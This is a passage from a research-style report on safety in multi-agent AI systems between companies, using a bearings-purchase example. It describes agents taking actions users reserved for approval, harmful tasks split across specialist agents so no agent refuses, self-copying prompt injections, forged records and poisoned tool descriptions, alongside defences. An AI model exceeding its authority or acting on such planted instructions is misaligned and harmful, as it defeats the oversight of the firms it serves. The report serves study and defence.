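A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially loaded words and tested four models. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where there had been none. For "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word, and this threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000. A trial with a few dozen agents may therefore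 not predict what thousands will do.

Tests on single agents can reveal some of these biases. Flint and colleagues measured how one agent responds to every possible memory, and simulations based on those measurements closely matched populations of real models. The usual test misses these biases because the agent starts with a blank history. Testing every memory was feasible in the experiment because two words and five remembered rounds allow fewer than 1,400 possible memories. A purchasing agent that has exchanged free text with dozens of suppliers has far too many possible histories to test them all.

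Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the conventions may not be spontaneous. They described the game to 14 models, most of which recognised it as a coordination game in which the best move after a success is to repeat it. The agents could therefore be reproducing published research from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents still have to adapt to the choices they encounter during the game. Recognising the game could explain why a population reaches agreement, but not why it settles on M rather than Q. A test of first choices misses this bias, which matters more for safety than where the bias comes from.

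The game is also far simpler than commerce. Its agents all run on the same model, meet at random and have no principals with money at stake. The game shows that group-level bias can arise, but not how often it arises among companies' agents.

### Coordination without messages

Agents can become coordinated even when they cannot communicate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a number, and a group succeeded if its ten numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or see one another's guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too low" by adding five, the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot, so they do better by reacting differently from one another.

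Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that the group carries jointly but no member carries alone. A lamp with two switches gives the idea. If the lamp is on only when exactly one switch is up, the position of either switch by itself says nothing about the lamp, but the two positions together determine it. One of Riedl's tests computes

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess adjusted for the target, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another. A positive result means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions can account for.

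Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules of the game, the second added a persona for each agent, with an occupation and personality, and the third also told agents to think about what other agents might do. The pooled results indicated synergy in all three. Only the third set produced groups in which the combined behaviour of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error, a sign that the agents had become coupled to a common pattern. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets, so somebody who looked only at success rates would have missed the change in coordination.

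The evidence for synergy is weaker than it appears from the pooled statistics. On the test above, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. Other tests and runs with three other large models supported the finding, but all used the same guessing task. Riedl did not test for harm. The experiment is useful here because the agents were linked only by a shared signal, as sellers are linked by a market price, and adding one instruction changed how they behaved as a group.

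### Dangerous capability spread across a network

Developers often test whether a model has a dangerous capability before they release it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that a network could cross a danger threshold that none of its agents crosses alone. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, and they call AGI spread over many agents "patchwork AGI".

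The argument starts from the uneven skills of current models. Agents also differ in their tools and software, so one agent can often do what another cannot. Companies have a reason to use cheap specialists instead of paying for the most capable model on every task. Protocols such as MCP and A2A let agents find and use one another's skills. If enough agents are connected, the network may be able to do things that no single agent can. In one example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the financial report.

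Such a network might emerge without a clear starting point. Its capability could grow gradually, or it could jump when somebody introduces better software for dividing up tasks, even if no individual agent changes. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. An operator can make the group more capable by improving only the routing and communication between agents, and tests of each agent would not detect the change.

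Tomašev and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and say that their framework concerns a future network. The financial report shows that agents can divide up work, but that falls far short of general intelligence. The report also doesn't show that the group can do more than the best single model, which might write the whole report itself with the same tools.

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether a network of agents can outperform a single model. The researchers posted problems on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents, through agents disguised as ordinary users, and scored the responses. The network did worse than individual frontier models on hard questions, and agents often failed even at counting in sequence. Most posts received no reply. When agents did respond to a task that required combining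 information from several posts, they often got it right, so the main obstacle was a lack of interaction rather than ability.

This is good evidence that having many agents is not enough to create collective capability. It is weaker evidence about companies' agents, because nobody on MoltBook assigned roles or paid agents to finish a job, as companies in a supply chain do. The danger that Tomašev and colleagues describe is therefore plausible but undemonstrated, and a large number of connected agents is not by itself a sign of it.

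### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

How a group can fail depends partly on what its members are trying to achieve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three types of failure on this basis.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same | They fail to cooperate | Two of the manufacturer's agents both notice the shortage of bearings, and each orders 2,000 |
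| **Conflict** | Different | They fail to cooperate | Rival manufacturers' agents each reserve more bearings than they need, and both factories run short of some sizes |
| **Collusion** | Usually competing | They cooperate where people want competition | Two suppliers' sales agents keep prices high |

Better alignment, meaning that each agent serves its principal more faithfully, does not remove all three failures. If two manufacturers want the same scarce bearings, perfectly loyal agents may fight harder over them. Remedies for one failure can also worsen another. A shared channel would help the manufacturer's two agents avoid a double order, but it would also make it easier for the suppliers' agents to fix prices.

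The disclosure of customer records does not fit neatly into any row, because neither agent's goal has to involve the other. Hammond and colleagues cover such cases through seven risk factors, conditions that make failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and security weaknesses specific to groups. Emergent agency includes cases where harmless systems combine into something with new capabilities or goals. The factors overlap, and they say the list may be incomplete. The list gives no probability for any of the failures, so it is best used as a set of questions to ask about a network.

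### What single-agent checks still achieve

Checking agents individually is still useful. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so if one agent can reach a forbidden result alone, every group that includes it can too. Testing agents separately can therefore rule out some networks before anyone attempts the harder job of testing agents together. The model is slightly too strict for real networks, where a second agent might block the first one's harmful action.

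Individual checks also reduce the number of errors that enter a network. Reid and colleagues note that many multi-agent failures spread or amplify one agent's mistake. The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues keeps basic safety requirements for each agent, including that it resists manipulation and can be reliably stopped. Contracts need such checks too, because a guarantee about the group doesn't hold if a member breaks its own promise.

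A company can make these checks more useful by assuming that any outside agent can publish whatever it receives, instead of asking whether its own agent can cause a disclosure alone. Under this assumption, the supplier's service agent fails the test if it can send customer records outside the company at all. The supplier needs no information about its counterparties to run this test, so it works even in an open setting. However, the test also rules out useful exchanges, such as sending a delivery address to an honest freight firm.

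## How roles, authority and information are divided among agents

The same agents can refuse a harmful request in one arrangement and carry it out in another. A decision architecture is the arrangement of roles, authority, information and the order of steps through which several agents and people reach a decision. In the bearings purchase, one agent might propose a supplier, another approve the price and a third send the payment. The architecture also determines what each agent can read and which one acts first. An approving agent that sees only the price cannot notice that the factory already has enough bearings. If that agent reads the proposer's reasoning before it looks at the quotes, it may simply agree.

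Many researchers write about the "topology" of a group of agents, but the term has no settled technical meaning. Strictly, it means only the pattern of links along which agents can send messages. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for three ways of organising agents that assess loans. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) uses "organizational architecture" for patterns of control and information flow.

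An agent's authority to act is separate from its ability. Two systems can run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves an action before it happens (*A Survey on Agentic Security*, 2025). In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file, and worked out the smallest group of people and agents that could bring about each one in three coding tools. Switching OpenAI's Codex from asking for approval to "Full Access" raised the number of outcomes the system could bring about only from 597 to 599, but the share the agent could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. A product's settings can also give a misleading picture of who holds authority. Another tool, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing, but it left the same outcomes within reach as the normal mode because the agent could still change files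 by running commands.

### Stars, chains and meshes

Suppose the manufacturer replaces its purchasing agent with four specialist agents. One finds suppliers, one compares quotes, one writes the order and one pays. In a star, a central agent called an orchestrator gives each specialist its task and collects the result, and the specialists never contact one another. In a chain, the specialists work in a fixed order and each receives the previous one's output. In a mesh, any specialist can pass work to any other, and no agent coordinates the work.

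| | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides the next step** | The orchestrator | Nobody; the order is fixed | Whichever agent has the task |
| **What the paying agent sees** | An instruction to pay an invoice | The order as the previous agent wrote it | Usually the original request |
| **Advantage** | One agent can check the whole purchase | The route is easy to trace | Any agent can notice a problem |
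| **Weakness** | The specialists can't tell if the orchestrator is wrong | A wrong quantity may look like a settled fact by the time of payment | Two agents may each assume that the other checked the price |

A diagram of the links between agents shows only which messages are possible. *MESA* (2026), a study of communication channels between agents, distinguishes possible messages from those that influence the result, which depend on the task. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that centrally controlled systems dominated published cases in 2025. A company is therefore probably more likely to have a star, or a tree with several levels of supervisors, than a mesh.

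### The same model in 13 configurations

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested how the arrangement of agents affects a system's response to a malicious user. They used 100 harmful browser tasks (such as phishing and fraud), 160 requests to write malicious code, and 44 harmful desktop tasks. They ran each model as a single agent and in up to 12 kinds of group, keeping the tasks and scoring the same.

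Hagag and colleagues varied roles, topology and memory separately. To vary roles, they used six groups of agents arranged as stars. In two of these, a planner handed its plan to one executor. In a third, which they call stepwise, the executor took a single action and then returned control to the planner. In the other three, an orchestrator directed two, three or four specialists, each limited to certain actions, such as clicking or scrolling. To vary topology, they put the four specialists in a chain and in a mesh. Finally, to vary memory, they let agents in the star and the mesh reread either their own reasoning or everyone's.

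The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in six of the configurations.

| Configuration | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Stepwise control | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

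Two specialist agents working in the browser completed 38% of the harmful tasks, compared with 10% for a single agent. They did no worse than the single agent on 42 harmless tasks, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the danger. Stepwise control reduced the share of harmful tasks completed to 3%.

No arrangement was safest in all three tests. Stepwise control did best in the browser, but in the coding test it let through more than twice as many harmful tasks as a single agent did. The star was the riskiest of the three topologies in the browser and the least risky in the other two tests. Shared memory also had mixed effects in the coding test, lowering the mesh's rate from 20.6% to 15.0% but raising the star's from 17.5% to 23.8%.

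#### How splitting a task hides its purpose

One browser task was to pose as a vendor and email a manager for confidential project details. A single GPT-4o agent recognised the deception and refused. In the star network, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, subject line and text, in that order, through separate instructions, and told another to click "Send". Each specialist starts with an empty history and sees only its current instruction. Typing an address into a form is harmless by itself, and neither specialist refused.

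This can't be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator had the full request and still refused less often. GPT-4o refused 75% of the harmful browser tasks at the planning stage when it worked alone, but only 45% when it directed four specialists. Hagag and colleagues suggest that orchestrators divide up tasks without judging whether they are safe, so no agent assesses the whole request. The orchestrator's instructions to manage a team and choose the next specialist may also contribute.

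In a chain, the purpose of a request can become less clear with each handoff. The coding chain ran from design to code, review and testing, like an ordinary engineering team, and refused only 8.1% of requests at the planning stage. By the time a harmful request reached the later agents, it probably looked like a normal specification. Agents in the mesh could see the whole goal, which may be why they completed so few harmful browser tasks, but they also completed only 81% of the harmless ones, the lowest share of any topology.

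#### Results for other models

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser test with five more models. The table again gives the percentage of harmful tasks completed.

| Model | Single agent | Star, two specialists | Star, four specialists | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 38 | 31 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 40 | 37 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 42 | 35 | 26 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
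| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 3% in the browser test or 1.2% in the coding test. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, which helps a model recognise harm from partial information. In the desktop test, however, the rate rose from 11.4% when GPT-5.4 worked alone to 15.9% with a planner and one executor. This was an increase from five to seven tasks out of 44, which is weak evidence that delegation made the model less safe.

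Small differences elsewhere in the study call for the same caution because language models judged the outcomes. After a first round of corrections, the researchers checked a tenth of the remaining logs and still disagreed with 7% of the judgements. They also left out monitoring agents, which a careful company might add, and attacks hidden in web pages.

#### When nobody intends harm

The way agents are organised can lead them to exceed their authority even when the user's request is innocent. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. One task, for example, was to check and prepare vendor payments but not make them. Agents organised in trees of supervisors completed 97.1% of the tasks, while networks of equal peers completed 86.1%. But the trees took reserved actions in 11.7% of tasks, compared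 with 0.7% for the peers. The trees' rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Deeper trees also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause.

Central control also has benefits. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations and found that groups whose agents worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while groups with a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4. The best arrangement depended on the task. Central coordination improved on a single agent by 80.8% in financial analysis, but every kind of group did worse than a single agent at planning a sequence of dependent steps. A manufacturer could therefore have good reason to choose a star even though it makes some misuse easier.

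### Does the arrangement matter more than the model?

Bajaj and colleagues make the stronger claim that safety depends on topology, not on a model's size or alignment. They had agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the sequential version, each agent read the earlier opinions and the last one decided. In the parallel version, the four worked independently and another agent, the judge, combined their answers.

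The first of the three problems they report is an order effect. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the sequential version approved between 36.4% and 95.4% of applications, depending only on the order in which the roles acted. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the range was 71.5% to 93.2%.

Information cascades, in which later agents follow earlier ones whether or not they are right, were most apparent in the large models. Agents in a sequence agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Four copies of one model may well give the same answer independently, so agreement alone is weak evidence of a cascade. Stronger evidence is that the large Llama agents agreed on different answers when their order changed, which is hard to explain unless later agents were following earlier ones.

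The parallel version removed the order effect, but with the small model it barely screened applicants. It approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Approval rates were nearly equal across ethnic groups because almost everyone got a loan, so the system could pass a fairness test and still be useless to a lender.

These results show that topology matters, but Bajaj and colleagues never varied alignment, so they could not test whether it matters too or compare the two. Model size did make a difference in their data. In the larger Llama model, the order effect shrank from 59 percentage points to 21.7, and the parallel version no longer lost its function, approving 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones. The cascades were the only effect that grew stronger.

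The study by Hagag and colleagues is a better test because it varied both the model and the arrangement. With two specialists in the browser, the harmful share ranged from 1% to 42% depending on the model. With GPT-4o, it ranged from 3% to 38% depending on the arrangement. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the arrangement, which contradicts the claim that only topology matters. With GPT-5.4, the arrangement hardly mattered. The models differ in general ability as well as safety training, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of alignment either.

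Topology seems to matter mainly because of what happens to information on its way to the agent that acts. In a later experiment, *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents relayed a claim, for example that a manager had approved an expense, to an agent that could request the payment. When the final message was the same whichever route it took, none of 27 comparisons across four models showed a large effect, defined as at least 10 percentage points. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons did, although no single effect recurred in three of the models.

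### Separating duties on purpose

Companies often require two people for a sensitive task, so that whoever orders the goods cannot also approve the payment. This principle, called separation of duties, long predates language models, and adding agents does not automatically achieve it. Chen and colleagues distinguish replication, where a new agent can do alone what another agent already could, from separation, where both must take part. If the manufacturer launches a second purchasing agent with the same access to its bank account, either agent can empty the account. Requiring a reviewing agent to approve every payment prevents either purchasing agent from doing this alone.

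The reviewer's approval is more reliable if ordinary software enforces it. Zhu and colleagues gave agents invalid proofs of authorisation and found that two of the four models requested the protected action anyway in more than half of the trials. The tool's software checked each proof and rejected every invalid one, as it was designed to, but it could not check whether a properly signed claim was true. Requiring signatures from two of three signers means an attacker must compromise two of them, provided that they do not share credentials, but an attacker who did so could still get paid for bearings that never shipped.

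*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies the same principle to writing. A Composer drafts a document and a Corroborator checks it against the sources. A Critic then judges whether the text answers the assignment without seeing the sources, so it cannot excuse a poor explanation on the grounds that the evidence exists. The Critic has no tool for retrieving the sources, so the restriction does not depend on it following instructions.

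The Corroborator found unsupported claims in 52% of the 733 documents it checked across 474 projects. In the 98 projects with full review scores, quality scores rose by an average of 25 points out of 100 between the first and last drafts. In one case, a user asked for a literature review but supplied only a list of search results. The Corroborator rejected the Composer's first draft because it invented themes. A later draft only listed the papers and scored 28. The Composer then declined to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives. That response scored 85, which was enough to pass.

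This demonstration is encouraging but is weak evidence that the structure caused the improvement. Waites had no single-agent system for comparison, used only Claude models and supervised the work throughout. The scores came from the system's own Critic, and the system revised drafts until the score reached 85, so some rise was built into the process. Random decisions would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites takes as a sign of genuine quality control. The Composer's prompt explicitly forbids fabrication, although Waites describes the refusal as behaviour that nobody instructed. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under his direction.

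Restricting information seems to help in this design but to do harm in the star that Hagag and colleagues tested, perhaps because of what the restricted agent still sees. The Critic sees the assignment and the whole draft and can block the result, while a form-filling specialist sees only one step. This suggests that the manufacturer should give its approving agent the original request and the complete order, even if it hides the purchasing agent's arguments to keep the approval independent. A person could fill the same role, though people who approve too many requests may stop reading them closely.

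### When the architecture spans several firms

In each of these experiments, a single designer chose the arrangement of agents and could record their messages. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) calls such systems closed. In the bearings purchase, however, nobody chooses the overall arrangement. The manufacturer might choose a star for its own agents, the supplier a chain and the freight firm a single agent.

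A company can read the topology of its own system from the configuration before deployment, but it cannot read a counterparty's, because A2A hides what is behind the other agent's address. The manufacturer cannot tell whether one agent or ten prepared the quote it receives, or whether anyone approved it. The supplier could also switch from a system with a reviewing agent to a faster one with no review, and the quotes might look the same. If the two firms had tested their agents together a month before the switch, that test would not have covered the new system.

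It is also easier to hide a purpose across firms than within one company, where the orchestrator has the whole request and could refuse it. Somebody who wanted parts for an illegal device could order each part from a different supplier. Each sales agent would see an ordinary order, and only the buyer would have the full picture. People can already do this with human salespeople, but agents could make it easier to spread an order over dozens of suppliers. Honest firms withhold context too. The supplier has no reason to tell the freight firm why the manufacturer needs the bearings, and may have promised not to.

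Separation of duties can fail without anyone noticing. The manufacturer may treat the supplier's confirmation and the freight firm's booking as independent evidence that the bearings exist, even if both rely on the same stock record. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for multiple signers assumes separate control of the credentials, which an outsider may be unable to verify.

The manufacturer can still design its own part of the network to depend less on the rest. It can keep proposing, approving and paying separate, and have the payment tool reject any order without a valid approval. Its approving agent can look up the delivery record itself instead of relying on a counterparty's summary. A marketplace could require members to say which of their agents can commit them to a deal, and to announce any changes. Suppliers would probably accept this more readily than a demand to disclose their whole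 architecture, which could reveal how they set prices.

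## How errors and malicious instructions spread between organisations

A fault in one company's agent can reach another company through the messages they exchange, a tool or registry they both use, or public content that both companies' agents read. The fault may be a mistake or the work of an attacker. In the bearings purchase, the manufacturer can inspect the messages it receives, but it has little control over a shared tool and may not know who wrote a web page that its agent reads.

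### One word with two meanings

Suppose the purchasing agent requests 2,000 bearings and enters 31 October in the "deadline" field. The manufacturer's systems define a deadline as the day goods must reach the factory, while the supplier's define it as the day they must leave the warehouse. The sales agent can ship on the 31st, so it accepts. The freight firm's agent books a truck for that day, and the bearings arrive on 3 November, after the production line has stopped. Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure, because each agent acts correctly on its own reading of the deadline and no log contains an error.

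The field "authorised" could cause a costlier mistake. The purchasing agent might enter "yes" once a manager has approved the price, although the manufacturer requires a second approval before it orders. The supplier's software treats the entry as a firm order, so the sales agent reserves the stock and orders replacements from a steelworks. The mistake now affects the steelworks too, although it has never dealt with the manufacturer.

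A fixed message format prevents neither mistake. Software can check that the deadline is a valid date, but not that both companies mean the same event by it. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) makes this criticism of MCP and A2A, which standardise the structure of a message but leave its meaning to be interpreted by the language model that reads it. FIPA-ACL, an older standard for agent messages, had a field for naming the vocabulary in use, but the field gave agents no way to reconcile different vocabularies.

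A marketplace can fix this by defining "deadline" as the time when the goods reach the buyer's address. Reid and colleagues recommend putting such definitions in the members' agreement, with a clause on whose reading prevails in a dispute. Members then have to agree on each term and convert their own records to match, and the definitions cover only the terms that somebody thought to define. In an open setting, nobody can impose a definition, but the purchasing agent can still ask the sales agent when the truck will reach the factory. This takes one extra message, but the manufacturer has to suspect that the word is ambiguous.

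A mistake is easier to correct before other agents build on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a false statement spreads through a group of agents with fixed lines of communication. It gains ground at first if

βρ(A) > δ

where β measures how readily agents adopt a claim from one another, δ measures how readily they correct it, and ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, rises with the number of links. If every agent exchanges messages with four others, ρ(A) is 4. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the left side is 0.4 and the falsehood spreads. With only two contacts each, the left side is 0.2 and the falsehood dies out.

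In the accompanying experiments, a bare false statement usually had almost no effect, but one that suited the sender's role did much more damage. A wrong delivery date from a sales agent, for example, would look ordinary. Corrections worked less well the later they came, so a final review is a weak safeguard. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), the agents recovered from a planted attack in at most 22% of cases.

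### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the data it works on as text, and it cannot always tell the two apart. In a prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in data that an agent will read, such as an email or a product brochure, hoping the agent will follow it. If the instruction also makes the agent repeat it to other agents, it can spread to agents that never read the original document.

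*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate self-copying instructions inside a multi-agent system. Lee and Tiwari used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 in chains where only the first agent read an outside document. A self-copying instruction could reach the last agent even when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages. An instruction that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent under those conditions.

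Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which agents met at random and talked. From one compromised agent, the instruction reached all ten agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 rounds, and all 20 in the next smallest after 6.3. This happened only when the planted text ranked high among the memories that agents retrieved; otherwise the instruction soon stopped spreading. GPT-4o followed the instruction less often than GPT-3.5 did, but carried it out more accurately when it did follow it.

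Those models are now old, but researchers have since made instructions spread between newer agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes instructions that copied themselves between unmodified agents on a test network. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a popular open-source product. In *CARI* (2026), a planted instruction passed through five coding agents in a row. Both results show that instructions can spread this way, but they don't measure how often it would happen.

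The evidence is better on how often a single agent follows malicious instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user. Attackers could read the agent's conversation before writing their attacks, which outsiders normally cannot do, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

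By autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. Automated attackers were more successful. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave their strongest attacker up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon withstood it in only 66 scenarios, and three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood it in one scenario. The researchers had switched off the protective software that normally surrounds the Gemini models, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions, so a model could not rely on recognising harm. The gap between models still matters to the manufacturer, because the manufacturer cannot see which model a supplier uses.

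#### Defences around the model

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies should not rely solely on the model's own resistance to attacks. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences outside the model on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Together, the defences cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.2% to 4.2%.

| Defence | Who can apply it | Effect in the test | What it misses |
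|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed messages** that list each contributor | Both companies, if they recognise each other's keys | Attacks through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8% | A deceived agent can sign a bad message |
| **Checks on text** entering and leaving each agent | Each company, for its own agents | Attacks through tool results fell from 43% to 9.5% | Unfamiliar forms of attack |
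| **Narrow permissions** | Each company, for its own agents | Stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role | Misuse of tools that the agent needs |
| **Watching for unusual traffic** | Whoever can see all the messages | Caught 84% of attempts to subvert the coordinating agent | Traffic inside other companies |

The figures probably understate what current attackers can do, because Paul and Nandy used older models, including GPT-4o, and a fixed set of attacks. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts could do better. Their result for signatures is hard to explain. They argue that a planted instruction cannot forge a signature, but a compromised agent holds a valid key and would sign the instruction along with the rest of its message.

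The defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, which hardly matters in a purchase. False alarms could matter more, because the text check wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages in the test workflow, about 30% of harmless jobs would trigger at least one alarm. Each alarm could delay an order between companies while somebody investigates.

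### What a summary leaves out

Current agents often reject text that openly gives them orders, but they can still accept a forged record. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records among files that agents searched to answer questions. Each forgery was dated before the record it claimed to correct and lacked the reference line that every genuine record had. They tested two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. In some runs the main model read the files itself, and in others it delegated the reading to another model.

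The table gives the number of questions, out of 180, on which the forgery produced a wrong answer.

| Tool and forgery | Main model alone | Cheaper model alone | Main model delegating to cheaper model | Main model delegating to equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

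Delegation did little harm when both models were equally strong. The failures came from delegating to a cheaper model, which companies do to save money. With five forged documents, Claude Code's main model pointed out the missing reference in all 180 cases when it read the files itself. The cheaper model's summaries mentioned the problem in only 96 cases, and the main model still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those.

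Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, but in their data the Claude Code system failed on 75 questions, fewer than the 136 that the cheaper model failed on alone. A strong main model did not guarantee safety either. Codex's main model, reading alone, accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases. When the researchers removed both flaws from that notice, Claude Code's main model accepted it in 175 cases.

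In the bearings purchase, a supplier might have a cheap model read a steelmaker's test certificates and tell the manufacturer that the bearings meet the required standard. The manufacturer would do better to request the certificates and have its own stronger agent read them, though this takes more computing and the supplier may consider them confidential. A good enough forgery would still fool the stronger agent, and to catch it the manufacturer would have to confirm the certificate with the steelmaker.

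### Shared tools and registries

Two companies that never exchange a message can still depend on the same tool. An agent chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions, and it reads the results they return, so an attacker can plant instructions in either. If the manufacturer and a hospital both use a popular currency converter, a malicious update could reach both on the same day.

Reid and colleagues review several experiments on this route. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that poisoned descriptions on live MCP servers were highly effective against agents. Qu and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the documentation of reusable agent skills and got past the safeguards of four major agent frameworks. The public register of software vulnerabilities already lists real incidents of this kind. Boisvert and colleagues contaminated a small part of the data used to train an agent's model.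 The resulting agents leaked confidential information with over 80% success, and a company that built on such a model would have the same flaw in its agents.

A publisher can protect a tool by signing each release. The registry provides the publisher's public key, and the agent's software refuses any version whose signature does not match. This stops an outsider from altering the converter on its way to users, but a dishonest publisher, or a thief with the publisher's private key, can still sign a harmful version. A signature also does not guarantee what a remote server will return later. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to treat the output of remote tools as untrusted, and to strip out or quarantine anything that looks like an instruction.

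Registry operators can vet tools and withdraw bad ones, which no single user can do for everyone else. But vetting delays new releases, including urgent fixes, and a withdrawal protects only agents whose software checks for withdrawals.

#### The Salesloft Drift breach

A breach in August 2025 exposed hundreds of companies through one shared AI product, a chat agent called Drift from the sales-software company Salesloft. Businesses connected Drift to their accounts on Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. Each connection used an access token, a digital credential that let Drift into the account without a password.

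Attackers stole these tokens and used them from 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of customer data, according to Google's threat researchers in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, which could allow further thefts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

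On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. This cut off every customer's connection at once, whether or not the attackers had used it. The investigators later found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to enter a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

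Nobody reported that the attackers had manipulated the chat agent itself, so the breach is evidence about shared access rather than prompt injection. A better-trained model would not have prevented it. Customers could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records and keeping passwords out of their sales notes. Tokens that expire quickly also help, though they require more frequent logins. But each customer could protect only its own account, and only Salesloft and the platforms could block the attack for all customers.

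### Public content that agents read

A purchasing agent may read trade forums to learn which suppliers deliver late. Anyone can post there, including people who write for agents rather than humans. The best-documented case is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents where Li and colleagues tested collective ability.

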